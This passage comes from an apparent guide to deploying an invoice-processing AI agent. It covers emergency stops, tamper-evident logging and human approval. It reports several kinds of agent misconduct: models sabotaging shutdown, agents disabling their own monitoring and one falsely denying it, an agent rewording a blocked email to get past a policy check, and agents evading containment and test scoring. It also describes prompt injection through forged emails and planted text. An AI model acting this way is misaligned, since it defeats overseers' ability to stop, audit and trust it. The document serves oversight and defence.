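A broad stop also affects activities that were never dangerous. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as equally dangerous to the one that had failed, but the government soon issued a similar order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself may explain part of the decline. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June 2026 was similarly broad. The company could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone.

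The usual reply to these objections is that a stop can be partial. When Tesla recalled two million cars over their Autosteer feature in 2023, the cars stayed on the road and received a software update that added warnings and restrictions. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let planes already in the air finish their flights. For the invoice agent, a partial stop could block payments and emails but let the agent keep reading and recording invoices. This would reduce the backlog, provided the fault isn't in the recording.

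A frightened clerk who has to choose between five grades of stop may pick one that is too weak. That is another reason to make the full payment hold the default and leave the finer choices to the accounts payable manager.

Fallback procedures further reduce the disruption caused by a stop. If a clerk needs six minutes for each invoice, 400 invoices take 40 hours, or a day's work for five people. The accounts department may no longer have five people once the agent has done the job for a year. But if conventional software can process the 300 invoices that match their orders exactly, the remaining 100 need only ten hours, and a list of suppliers who can't wait shows the clerks where to begin. Clerks need to practise processing invoices by hand occasionally, or they will forget how. A workable fallback also makes people more willing to use the stop, because a treasurer who expects a hold to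 paralyse the department will be tempted to wait for more evidence.

### Agents that interfere with shutdown

An agent can obstruct its own emergency stop. Staying on helps with almost any goal, so researchers predicted long ago that capable systems might avoid being switched off. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for certain models, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The models included GPT-5 and Grok 4, which newer models have since replaced, so these rates may not apply to an agent bought today.

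Resistance to shutdown appears less often in more realistic settings. In a January 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which Perez also cites, tests of resistance to shutdown in ordinary, harmless situations found misaligned behaviour about 16% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the motives tested. Perez found only two examples in his 1,213 incidents: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political subject after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither looks much like an agent planning for its own survival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a more serious warning, though they were evading their containment and the scoring of their test, which is not quite the same as resisting an order to stop.

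The standard reply is that a stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation, and the hold in the accounting system meets that requirement. The invoice agent should not have permission to lift the hold, change its settings or restart its own runs.

### Agents that obey the wrong person

An agent may also stop too readily. The agent mentioned earlier, which shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger, had judged who its owner was mainly from a display name and the tone of the conversation.

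The invoice agent could be tricked in a similar way. An email that appears to come from the finance director might tell it to cancel every queued payment because of suspected fraud. The agent's role allows this. If it complied, suppliers would go unpaid, and the sender could use the confusion to email them, or the clerk, with "corrected" bank details. The agent should treat such a message as a report and pass it to the accounts payable manager.

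The system that carries out the stop has to check who is asking. Khan's gate requires a code computed with a secret key for every approval or rejection, and in tests it refused forged approvals and rejections. This check wouldn't help if someone stole the key or tricked the person holding it.

Strict checks on who can use an emergency stop can also shut out the person best placed to act. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. An oven needs a physical switch that anyone can reach. Payments can have a stricter rule, because a supplier who phones doesn't need to be able to put a payment on hold, as long as the call goes to someone in accounts who can.

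## What a transaction log records and what it leaves out

On the Wednesday when the manufacturer held its payment queue, the IT engineer had to match every payment request from the harness with an acceptance or refusal in the accounting system. That works only if both systems recorded each action as it happened. Agent software produces plenty of records, but engineers designed many of them for other purposes, and an auditor who treats those as a transaction log can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

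### Traces, transcripts and written reasoning

A debugging trace helps engineers find faults and slow steps. It might record that a call to the accounting system failed twice and then took 240 milliseconds. Engineers may delete traces after a week or keep them for only one run in ten. A conversation transcript holds the text that went into the model and came out of it. Written reasoning is text in which many models work through a problem before answering. A transaction log covers only consequential actions, but it must include all of them and still be usable as evidence months later.

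*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) distinguishes the calls an agent proposes from the calls the system executes. The two can differ when the system checks calls before executing them. If the model requests a payment of €14,300 and the accounting system holds it, the transcript contains a payment request, but no money has moved.

The paper also distinguishes what the agent could see from what a later assessor can see. An auditor who reviews Tuesday's wrong payments knows that the supplier register was faulty, but the agent didn't, so the log has to record what the register returned at the time.

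Transcripts can also lose material. When a context grows too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. An engineer who saves only the final context may find no sign of a limit that the finance director set at the start.

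### What an entry contains

OpenAI advises companies to record at least who started the task, which agent acted, the relevant policy, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result and its effect. The two entries below, from the invoice agent's morning, cover the bearings payment and the request to change a packaging supplier's bank account.

| Field | Bearings payment | Change of bank account |
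|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:13:07 | 11:05:42 |
| Person behind the task | Finance director, through the standing delegation | Finance director, through the standing delegation |
| Agent and version | Invoice agent, with the versions of its model, harness and instructions | The same |
| Task grant | One payment of up to €8,240 to the bearings supplier | Read records and send queries |
| Policy applied | Payment rules, version 12: all satisfied | Invoice processor role: may not change supplier records |
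| Approval | None required | None requested |
| Action and target | Schedule €8,240 to the supplier's registered account | Replace the supplier's registered account |
| Records used | Purchase order and goods-received record | Emailed letter |
| Result | Accepted | Refused |
| Effect | One payment added to the queue | None |

The log needs separate fields for result and effect because the accounting system accepts the payment at 10:13 but sends the money at 16:00. The system should then write another entry with the same reference number. Until that entry exists, no one can confirm from the log that the supplier was paid.

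The refused request belongs in the log even though it changed nothing, because three such requests in one morning could mean that a fraudster is writing to the manufacturer in several suppliers' names. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to log refusals. In its example, a policy check blocks an email that an agent tries to send, and the agent then rewords it and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

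The log should record more than the fact that an action was approved. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes approval receipts that preserve who decided, what they decided, when, for which workflow and through which source. It also calls for a record of what the system relied on at the time, because without it a later replay shows only a history of statuses. For the €14,300 invoice, that record would include the invoice and order that the accounts payable manager saw before releasing the payment. The log should also record how many times the system has used each approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which an agent that retried a step or resumed after a crash could act on a single approval several times.

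Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts when a log is checked against a rule: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that if a rule depends on a field which none of the relevant entries contains, the verdict is always the third, however many entries there are. For example, suppose the manufacturer's entries omit the date of the last change of bank account, and the register keeps only the newest date. Nobody can then check in March whether a payment in January obeyed the rule that holds payments after a recent change.

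### How a hash chain exposes changes

A log that an administrator can secretly edit is weak evidence against that administrator. A tamper-evident log lets others detect edits, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, written H, which turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). Changing one digit of an amount produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

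Haber and Stornetta proposed linking records through their hashes in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). In a log, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ joins the two. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

Suppose the log has 6,000 entries and someone changes the payee in entry 2,114. The entry no longer matches its stored hash, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the change. If the person replaces that hash too, entry 2,115 will fail the check, because its hash was computed from the old one. To hide the change, they must recompute all 3,887 hashes from entry 2,114 to the end. An ordinary computer can do that in well under a second, so the chain by itself only exposes changes made by someone who can't rewrite the rest of the log.

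Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes the last 100, the remaining 5,900 still form a valid chain, because no hash depends on a later entry.

A company can detect a shortened or recomputed log by keeping a copy of the latest hash where someone tampering with the log can't change it, because the altered log won't reproduce that hash. Entries written since the last copy remain vulnerable, so if the company sends a copy to an outside party every ten minutes, someone could still rewrite up to ten minutes of the log.

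### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

An auditor checking an old entry against the latest hash in a hash chain has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Ralph Merkle described the method in *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (1987), and Crosby and Wallach applied it to logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009).

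The log software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For four entries, the root is

H( H(H(e₁) ‖ H(e₂)) ‖ H(H(e₃) ‖ H(e₄)) )

To prove that e₃ is in the log, the manufacturer supplies e₃, the hash of e₄, and the combined hash of e₁ and e₂. The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the outside copy. Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

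The manufacturer could give the bearings supplier such a proof in a dispute without revealing any other supplier's payments. The proof shows that the entry was in the log when the software computed the root. The entry could still be false, and other entries could be missing.

### Who keeps the outside copy

Someone who cannot edit the log should keep the root. At the manufacturer, that rules out the security manager, who runs the log store, and the IT engineer, who runs the harness. The internal auditor could keep it in a system that neither of them administers, but an external auditor would be better because a dispute might involve the manufacturer's own management.

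Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, storage that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and digital signatures. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. A signature lets an outsider verify an entry without relying on the system that wrote it. But whoever holds the signing key can also sign a false history, so the outside copy is still needed. Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes that the operator can't rewrite the store, so it doesn't cover the risk that separate custody addresses.

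*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) goes further and publishes its roots on a public blockchain, for disputes between organisations where neither side trusts the other's computers. Publishing one root for every 100 entries cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The entries stay private. For a manufacturer with one external auditor, an automatic email containing the latest root would probably be enough.

### Writing the entry before acting

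A company handbook can require an entry for every payment, but software can still make payments without one. Logging is compulsory in the technical sense only when the action can't proceed until the log store has saved the entry. For the bearings payment, the sequence would be:

1. The accounting system checks the request against the role, the rules and the credential.
2. It sends the log store an entry that describes the payment it is about to schedule.
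3. The log store saves the entry permanently and confirms this.
4. The accounting system adds the payment to the queue.
5. It sends a second entry with the result.

If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the accounting system refuses the payment. If the system crashes between steps 3 and 5, the log contains the intended payment but no result, so the engineer knows which payment to look up. If the payment were made before it was logged, a crash could leave it with no entry, and the engineer wouldn't know to look for it.

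Checking and recording an agent's tool calls adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and produces signed, hash-chained records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. For 99% of 1,000 calls, the added delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

The loss of availability is more serious, because the agent can't pay anyone while the log store is down. If the accounting system and the log store each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are working at the same time about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999). The agent is then unable to schedule payments for about 17.5 hours a year, up from just under 9. A second log store would help if a confirmation from either were enough, but somebody would have to merge the two logs after a failure.

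An attacker could also block payments by filling the log store with useless entries. Shah and Kathrotia list this kind of flooding among the problems their design leaves open. A limit on entries per run would help against a single agent stuck in a loop, but less against someone who sends 10,000 fake invoices.

The emergency stop should be exempt from this rule. If the payment hold had to wait for a confirmation, a broken log store could keep the manufacturer from stopping wrong payments. The accounting system should impose the hold immediately and save the log entry locally until the log store works again.

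### How complete agents' logs are

Shah and Kathrotia measured how much an investigator loses when a log contains only tool calls. They built a small harness, ran 240 simulated tasks and inserted a fault into half of them. One fault was reusing an old approval after the system had restored an earlier state, and another was dropping a user's constraint during compaction. A program then worked backwards through the records to find the step where the fault began.

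The right step was found in 16.7% of the faulty runs with a log of tool calls alone, in 10.8% with a common tracing format, and in 98.3% with the full records, which also covered changes to the agent's context and memory.

The last figure overstates how well the records work, since the researchers chose both the faults and the fields. The results from removing fields are more useful. Success fell to 48.3% without the links between each piece of content and its source, and to 65% without the authorisation records and the identifiers of saved states. Companies that can't record every field could start with the links. The researchers have not yet tested the records on agents in production.

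Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly capture inputs, outputs and timing but less often reasoning or permissions. This is a problem for auditors, who usually want to know whether the agent was allowed to do something. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found that the recordings accompanying three safety benchmarks left out even more. They rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

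Researchers made those recordings to score agents, so they may contain much less detail than a bank's production logs. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of company logs.

### Actions that never reach the log

A log in the harness doesn't record anything that bypasses the harness, such as a payment made through the accounting system's old spreadsheet import. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their design doesn't solve this problem.

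The usual response is to log at the resource. Here, the accounting system writes its own entry for every payment, whatever route the request took. That entry contains little about the task, but the harness's log shows which invoice started the run. The manufacturer can join the two logs if both include the same reference number. Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine records from inside the agent's software with observations from outside it.

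The manufacturer can also look for missing entries by comparing the log with the world. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) formalises this comparison. D is the set of changes found by comparing the company's records before and after a run, and S is the set of actions that the log lists as successfully executed. The log passes if

D = S

The comparison between the log and the actual changes matches both the operation and its target, and counts repeated changes separately, so two identical payments need two entries. A change with no entry means that something bypassed the log. If the bank statement has 401 payments and the log has 400, somebody has to explain the extra payment. If the log lists an action as done but there is no matching change, the action failed.

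This check misses actions that leave the records unchanged. For example, emailing the suppliers' price list to a competitor changes nothing in the accounting system. Recording that email requires a separate log in the mail system.

### Who acted and who wrote the entry

When an account is shared, the log can't show who acted, and separate accounts still don't show the whole chain of responsibility. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not the agent that assigned the task. Every handover to a sub-agent therefore needs its own entry, with the identifier of the run that started the work.

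Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace each consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

If the identifying records are gone, investigators can recover only part of what happened. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a faint statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it. After the researchers removed all the agents' names, the method's rate of attribution to individual agents was 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the alternatives. That could give investigators a lead, but it doesn't replace logging who did what.

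A log's reliability also depends on what writes its entries. If the invoice agent wrote its own entries, it could misread an account number and record a payment to the wrong account as a payment to the right one. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness's ordinary code write each record, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The agent can't modify the store where the records are kept.

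Outsiders can also interfere by planting text that resembles a genuine record. Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple check on where an action's details came from. A single planted line defeated it in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The attack stopped working when the check accepted only details tied to the look-up that had returned them. The invoice agent's harness should therefore record a bank account as coming from the supplier register only if the harness itself fetched it there, and should ignore an invoice's claim that its details were "verified by the register".

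### Reconstructing what an agent relied on

Even accurate entries may not let an investigator work out which document a payment was based on. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with 64 actions from saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. Before acting, each agent had to list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as "in-3". Two other models, acting as investigators, then had to identify which earlier records contained a particular value, such as a recipient's account number, and which of those records the agent had cited.

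In 28 cases, answering the second question required a table that matched the labels to the records. Without the table, the justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source or gave another unsupported answer in 26 of these cases, and 22 of those answers happened to be right. GPT-5.6 Luna gave unsupported answers in 21 cases, and 12 happened to be right.

With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A short conventional program that only matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table.

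A correct guess is a problem in an investigation because nobody can tell it from a wrong one using the evidence supplied. Asking a second model may not help. In 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so their agreement would have looked like proof. The manufacturer should keep the table with the log and use conventional software for such look-ups. Yun and colleagues did not test human investigators, who might be more willing to say that they don't know.

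### Agents that weakened their monitoring

An agent with enough access can damage the record of its own behaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. In each, an agent took routine instructions as permission to weaken its own monitoring. One agent suppressed alerts to the security team. The other removed a connection to the monitoring system and then falsely told the user it hadn't.

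OpenAI said this could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that is only trying to finish a job can still leave investigators without the evidence they need. The false denial is also a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of whether its log is complete.

The simplest protection is to give the agent no permission to change monitoring, alerts or log settings. That is easy for an invoice agent but harder for a coding agent whose job includes editing the software that produces the records. A person should have to approve any change to that software, and a separate log store should record the change.

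The manufacturer can also set up an alert in case logging stops. If the harness sends the log store a short signal every minute, the log store can alert the security manager after five minutes without one. The alert has to come from the log store because an agent that disabled the harness's logging might also disable the harness's alerts.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A log can show that the invoice agent paid a haulier twice without showing why. OpenAI points out that records from an access gateway show what an agent attempted, while those from the harness can help explain its purpose. The model's written reasoning seems to offer the most direct explanation. For example, it might include the sentence "The second invoice covers a separate delivery, so I will pay it."

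That sentence is good evidence that the model produced those words before the payment, but weaker evidence that they describe what caused the payment. A hidden instruction in the invoice could have influenced both the payment and the explanation. Yun and colleagues make the same distinction about the inputs an agent cites, since a saved citation establishes what the agent stated but not what it relied on internally.

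Some tools reconstruct reasoning that the agent never wrote down. Wang and colleagues describe Watson, which infers possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. Reasoning inferred this way is less direct evidence than reasoning the agent wrote down, so a log should clearly label it as an inference.

An engineer could test an explanation by running the agent again without the suspicious sentence. If the agent still pays twice, the sentence probably wasn't necessary. But the agent may not repeat the original behaviour even with the sentence left in. In an earlier experiment, Yun and colleagues reran one incident twice with the suspect input and twice without it. The incident didn't recur in any of the four runs, so they couldn't tell whether the input had caused it.

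Written reasoning is still worth keeping as a source of leads. ABC News reports that both OpenAI agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards before weakening them. OpenAI presumably learned this from something the agents wrote. In the haulier's case, the auditor can check the written claim about a separate delivery against the goods-received records.

### Reading thousands of entries

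If the manufacturer's agent produces 15 entries for each of the 400 invoices it handles each day, the log grows by 6,000 entries a day. Storage isn't a problem, since at 524 bytes each, the average for Shah and Kathrotia's records, a day's entries would take up about 3 megabytes. But reading them all at five seconds each would take more than eight hours.

Sampling makes the work manageable and is good at finding common errors. If the internal auditor checks 20 of the day's 400 payments at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 65% when 20 payments are wrong, but about 10% when only two are. The auditor should therefore check every unusually large payment and sample the rest.

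Automated rules can check every entry, but their accuracy is limited by what the records contain. Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to the benchmark recordings, including one that requires approval before a payment. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. At the 79.2% rate, a reviewer would have to look at about 317 of the manufacturer's 400 invoices.

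The recordings contained no approvals, so the payment rule flagged every payment it detected. If the log included approvals, the rule could flag only the payments without one.

A model can also search the log for behaviour that no rule describes. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI that reviewed the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. For the invoice agent, a review after each run would leave time to cancel most payments but not to recall emails.

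### Private data in the log

A thief or a curious employee would learn more from a fuller log. It may bring together suppliers' bank accounts, the text of emails and a history of every approval the accounts payable manager gave. OpenAI advises companies to keep the references and decisions that reviewers need, but as little of the content as possible.

If a log replaces a bank account number with its hash, anyone with a list of the manufacturer's 900 suppliers and their account numbers could still identify it by hashing each number and looking for a match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and an encrypted or access-controlled store for text that reviewers may need in full. Screenshots are harder to protect because a hash can't replace an image that an auditor has to look at. Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving only part of the screen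 or blacking out personal data first.

Removing an old entry from a hash chain breaks the links after it. If the entry holds only a keyed hash of the sensitive text, and the text is stored elsewhere, the manufacturer can delete the text without breaking the chain. The law may limit when it can do so, because some rules for brokers, electricity grids and AI systems require companies to keep logs.

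Deletion also limits later investigations. If the manufacturer has deleted the text of an email to the document-signing service, an auditor can still use the log to prove that the agent sent something at 14:20, but not to find out whether the agent agreed to another year's subscription in that email.

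## Human approval of individual actions

Human approval is meant to be an explicit decision by an authorised person, but the software can accept a click from someone who has barely considered the action. For example, when an accounts payable manager releases a €14,300 payment, the log records who released it and when, but not whether the manager read the invoice.

### Approval, oversight and review

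An action needs approval if it will not go ahead until a person allows it. The €14,300 payment needs approval because it is held until the manager releases it. The bearings payment goes out at 16:00 unless someone stops it, so it does not need approval. A treasurer who watches the queue and can hold it is exercising human oversight, which is supervision by a person who can intervene, whether or not each action needs approval. The internal auditor who reads the log the next morning is reviewing after the fact.

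The finance director's explicit decision to put the agent into use covered a type of work, so it can't count as approval of a particular invoice that arrives six months later.

Experienced users of coding agents tend to shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent and interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

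### What makes an approval a decision

The manager first needs to know what the action will do, which many prompts don't explain. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a short set-up script. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. For a payment, the manager needs to see at least the payee, the amount, the matching order and anything unusual, such as a new bank account.

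The manager also needs time. If 40 held payments arrive at 15:58, there are three seconds for each before the day's payments leave.

The approver's competence matters too, and frequent use of agents doesn't seem to build it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of these defects and the six beginners fixed 16.7%, but people who had used agents more did no better.

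Finally, the manager must be free to refuse, and the refusal must prevent the action. A manager who has to justify every late payment to the head of purchasing is less free to refuse than their formal authority suggests. Khan's tests showed that some agent frameworks let actions through while a person is still deciding. Even when a refusal blocks an action, the agent may try to get the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends keeping boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. If the manager refuses the €14,300 payment, the refusal must also block any attempt to split it into smaller payments.

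### Batches, summaries and timeouts

Suppose a manager approves a list headed "200 payments, €310,000" with one click. Spending two minutes on each payment would take six hours and 40 minutes, so the manager has not decided on them individually. A forged invoice for €6,000 would be less than 2% of the total. The click can still be a real decision about the batch if the manager checks batch-level information, such as the total and the number of changed bank accounts, and can remove individual payments. The log should then record one batch approval and the checks the manager made, not 200 separate approvals.

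A summary written by the agent is a weaker basis for approval, because a manager who reads only "matches the order, supplier confirmed the price" is approving the agent's description of the payment, which may be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched a participant use an agent to order a pizza. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained two. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) points out that researchers have studied how people read such accounts, but that the question of what the accounts contain comes first. The manager can use the agent's summary as a guide, provided the amount, payee and order come directly from the accounting system.

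Letting an action proceed when nobody responds in time is a form of oversight that gives people a chance to object but doesn't require their approval. If a payment goes out because the manager didn't answer within 30 minutes, nobody decided on it, so the log shouldn't name the manager as the approver. Refusing the payment by default keeps the approval requirement, but a supplier could then go unpaid while the manager is on holiday, so the manufacturer needs a deputy with the same authority.

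### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe.

There is more direct evidence that many people don't read the prompts. Of 16 users questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompts told the user too little.

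A study funded by Anthropic tested whether human reviewers would refuse a dangerous action. It gave 1,053 professional testers a coding task without telling them which behaviour was under study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

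Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. A treasurer releasing real money would probably be more careful. But Anthropic also found more harm with manual approval in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

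People without a software background also often approve actions that go beyond the user's request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. About 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

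### Automation bias and fading attention

People who work with a system that is usually right tend to accept its output instead of looking for their own evidence, which is called automation bias. They also watch the system less closely, which researchers call complacency. Bainbridge described the underlying problem as one of the "ironies of automation". When a machine does the routine work, the people left to supervise it get less of the practice they need to step in.

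Reviewers' confidence in their work offers little protection against missed errors. In the programming study, participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, and in 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

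Attention can also fade within a single session. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. If payment approvals followed the same pattern, a manager working down a long list would be much less likely to catch a forgery near the bottom than near the top.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over a period of months, through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. They left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so they weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the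 extra trust, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They think habit under a growing workload fits the data better, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

One failure can restore a reviewer's attention, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single warning won't keep a manager alert for months.

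### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can also make matters worse, because a person's presence makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets its vendor and the agency using it avoid responsibility. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on that oversight.

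Green was writing about government algorithms, before agents of this kind were in use, but the 13.6% catch rate shows the same problem even more plainly. Later experiments indicate that performance depends partly on what reviewers see and how much they have to review. In one experiment described below, people approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 24% with a much better one. This weakens the claim that people can't do the job, but not Green's demand for evidence. Few companies seem to know how many bad payments their approvers would catch.

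Green's point about responsibility is harder to answer. If the manufacturer gives its manager 400 payments a day to approve and one turns out to be forged, the record shows that the manager approved it, even though the finance director designed a job that nobody could do well.

### Reviewing 400 payments a day

Approving 400 payments at two minutes each takes 13 hours and 20 minutes. That is nearly two full-time jobs, and a third of the 40 hours that clerks would need to process the invoices by hand.

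A threshold reduces the load. Suppose the day's payments come to €650,000, most of them small.

| Payments a person approves | Number | Review time | Value that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 13 h 20 min | None |
| Above €1,000 | 160 | 5 h 20 min | €80,000 (12%) |
| Above €5,000 | 40 | 1 h 20 min | €320,000 (49%) |
| Above €10,000 | 8 | 16 min | €540,000 (83%) |

The €1,000 threshold removes 60% of the work and leaves only 12% of the money unreviewed, which seems a good trade-off, but a fraudster who learns of it can send invoices for €950. The €5,000 threshold would also let the €1,900 subscription renewal through without review.

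A risk score chooses payments by signs of trouble, such as a new supplier, a changed bank account or an unusual amount. Over 20 working days the manufacturer makes 8,000 payments. Suppose 20 are bad, and the score flags 16 of those along with 5% of the good ones. The manager then has about 415 payments to review in the month, or 42 minutes' work a day, and four bad payments go out unseen. The share of bad payments stopped is

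share stopped = share flagged × share caught among those flagged

If 80% of the bad payments are flagged and the manager catches half of those, the manager stops 40% of the bad payments, or eight of the 20. A manager who reviewed all 8,000 payments but caught only 13.6% of the bad ones, the rate for Anthropic's testers, would stop fewer than three. Reviewing only the flagged payments stops more bad ones as long as the manager catches more than 17% of the bad payments among them (0.136 ÷ 0.8). That seems achievable, since about one in 26 flagged payments is bad, compared with one in 400 overall, and the manager has more time for each.

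The score has to be good at identifying the agent's mistakes, and overall accuracy doesn't measure this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 400 invoices a day, that would be about 157 reviews compared with 118, a difference of more than an hour of reviewing.

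### What a person can add

Rules and scores cover problems that somebody anticipated. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so people need to judge some of them while the agent is working. A manager may know things that aren't in the accounting system, such as that the company is about to change its document-signing service, or that a supplier's owner died last week and someone else has started sending its invoices.

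An approval also makes one person, such as a manager, responsible for an action before it happens. The manager can ask the head of purchasing about a strange order, delay the payment, and later explain the decision to an auditor. Holding the manager responsible is fair only if they had enough information and time to decide, and a real chance to refuse.

People object more often when they are asked to approve something worth their attention. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to carry out single actions, but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. The gap probably overstates how much more carefully users review plans, because they may reject a plan merely to get a better one. But a plan gives them something to think about, and they see far fewer plans than requests for single actions.

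Anthropic has an automated check on agents' actions but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

### Fewer and clearer prompts

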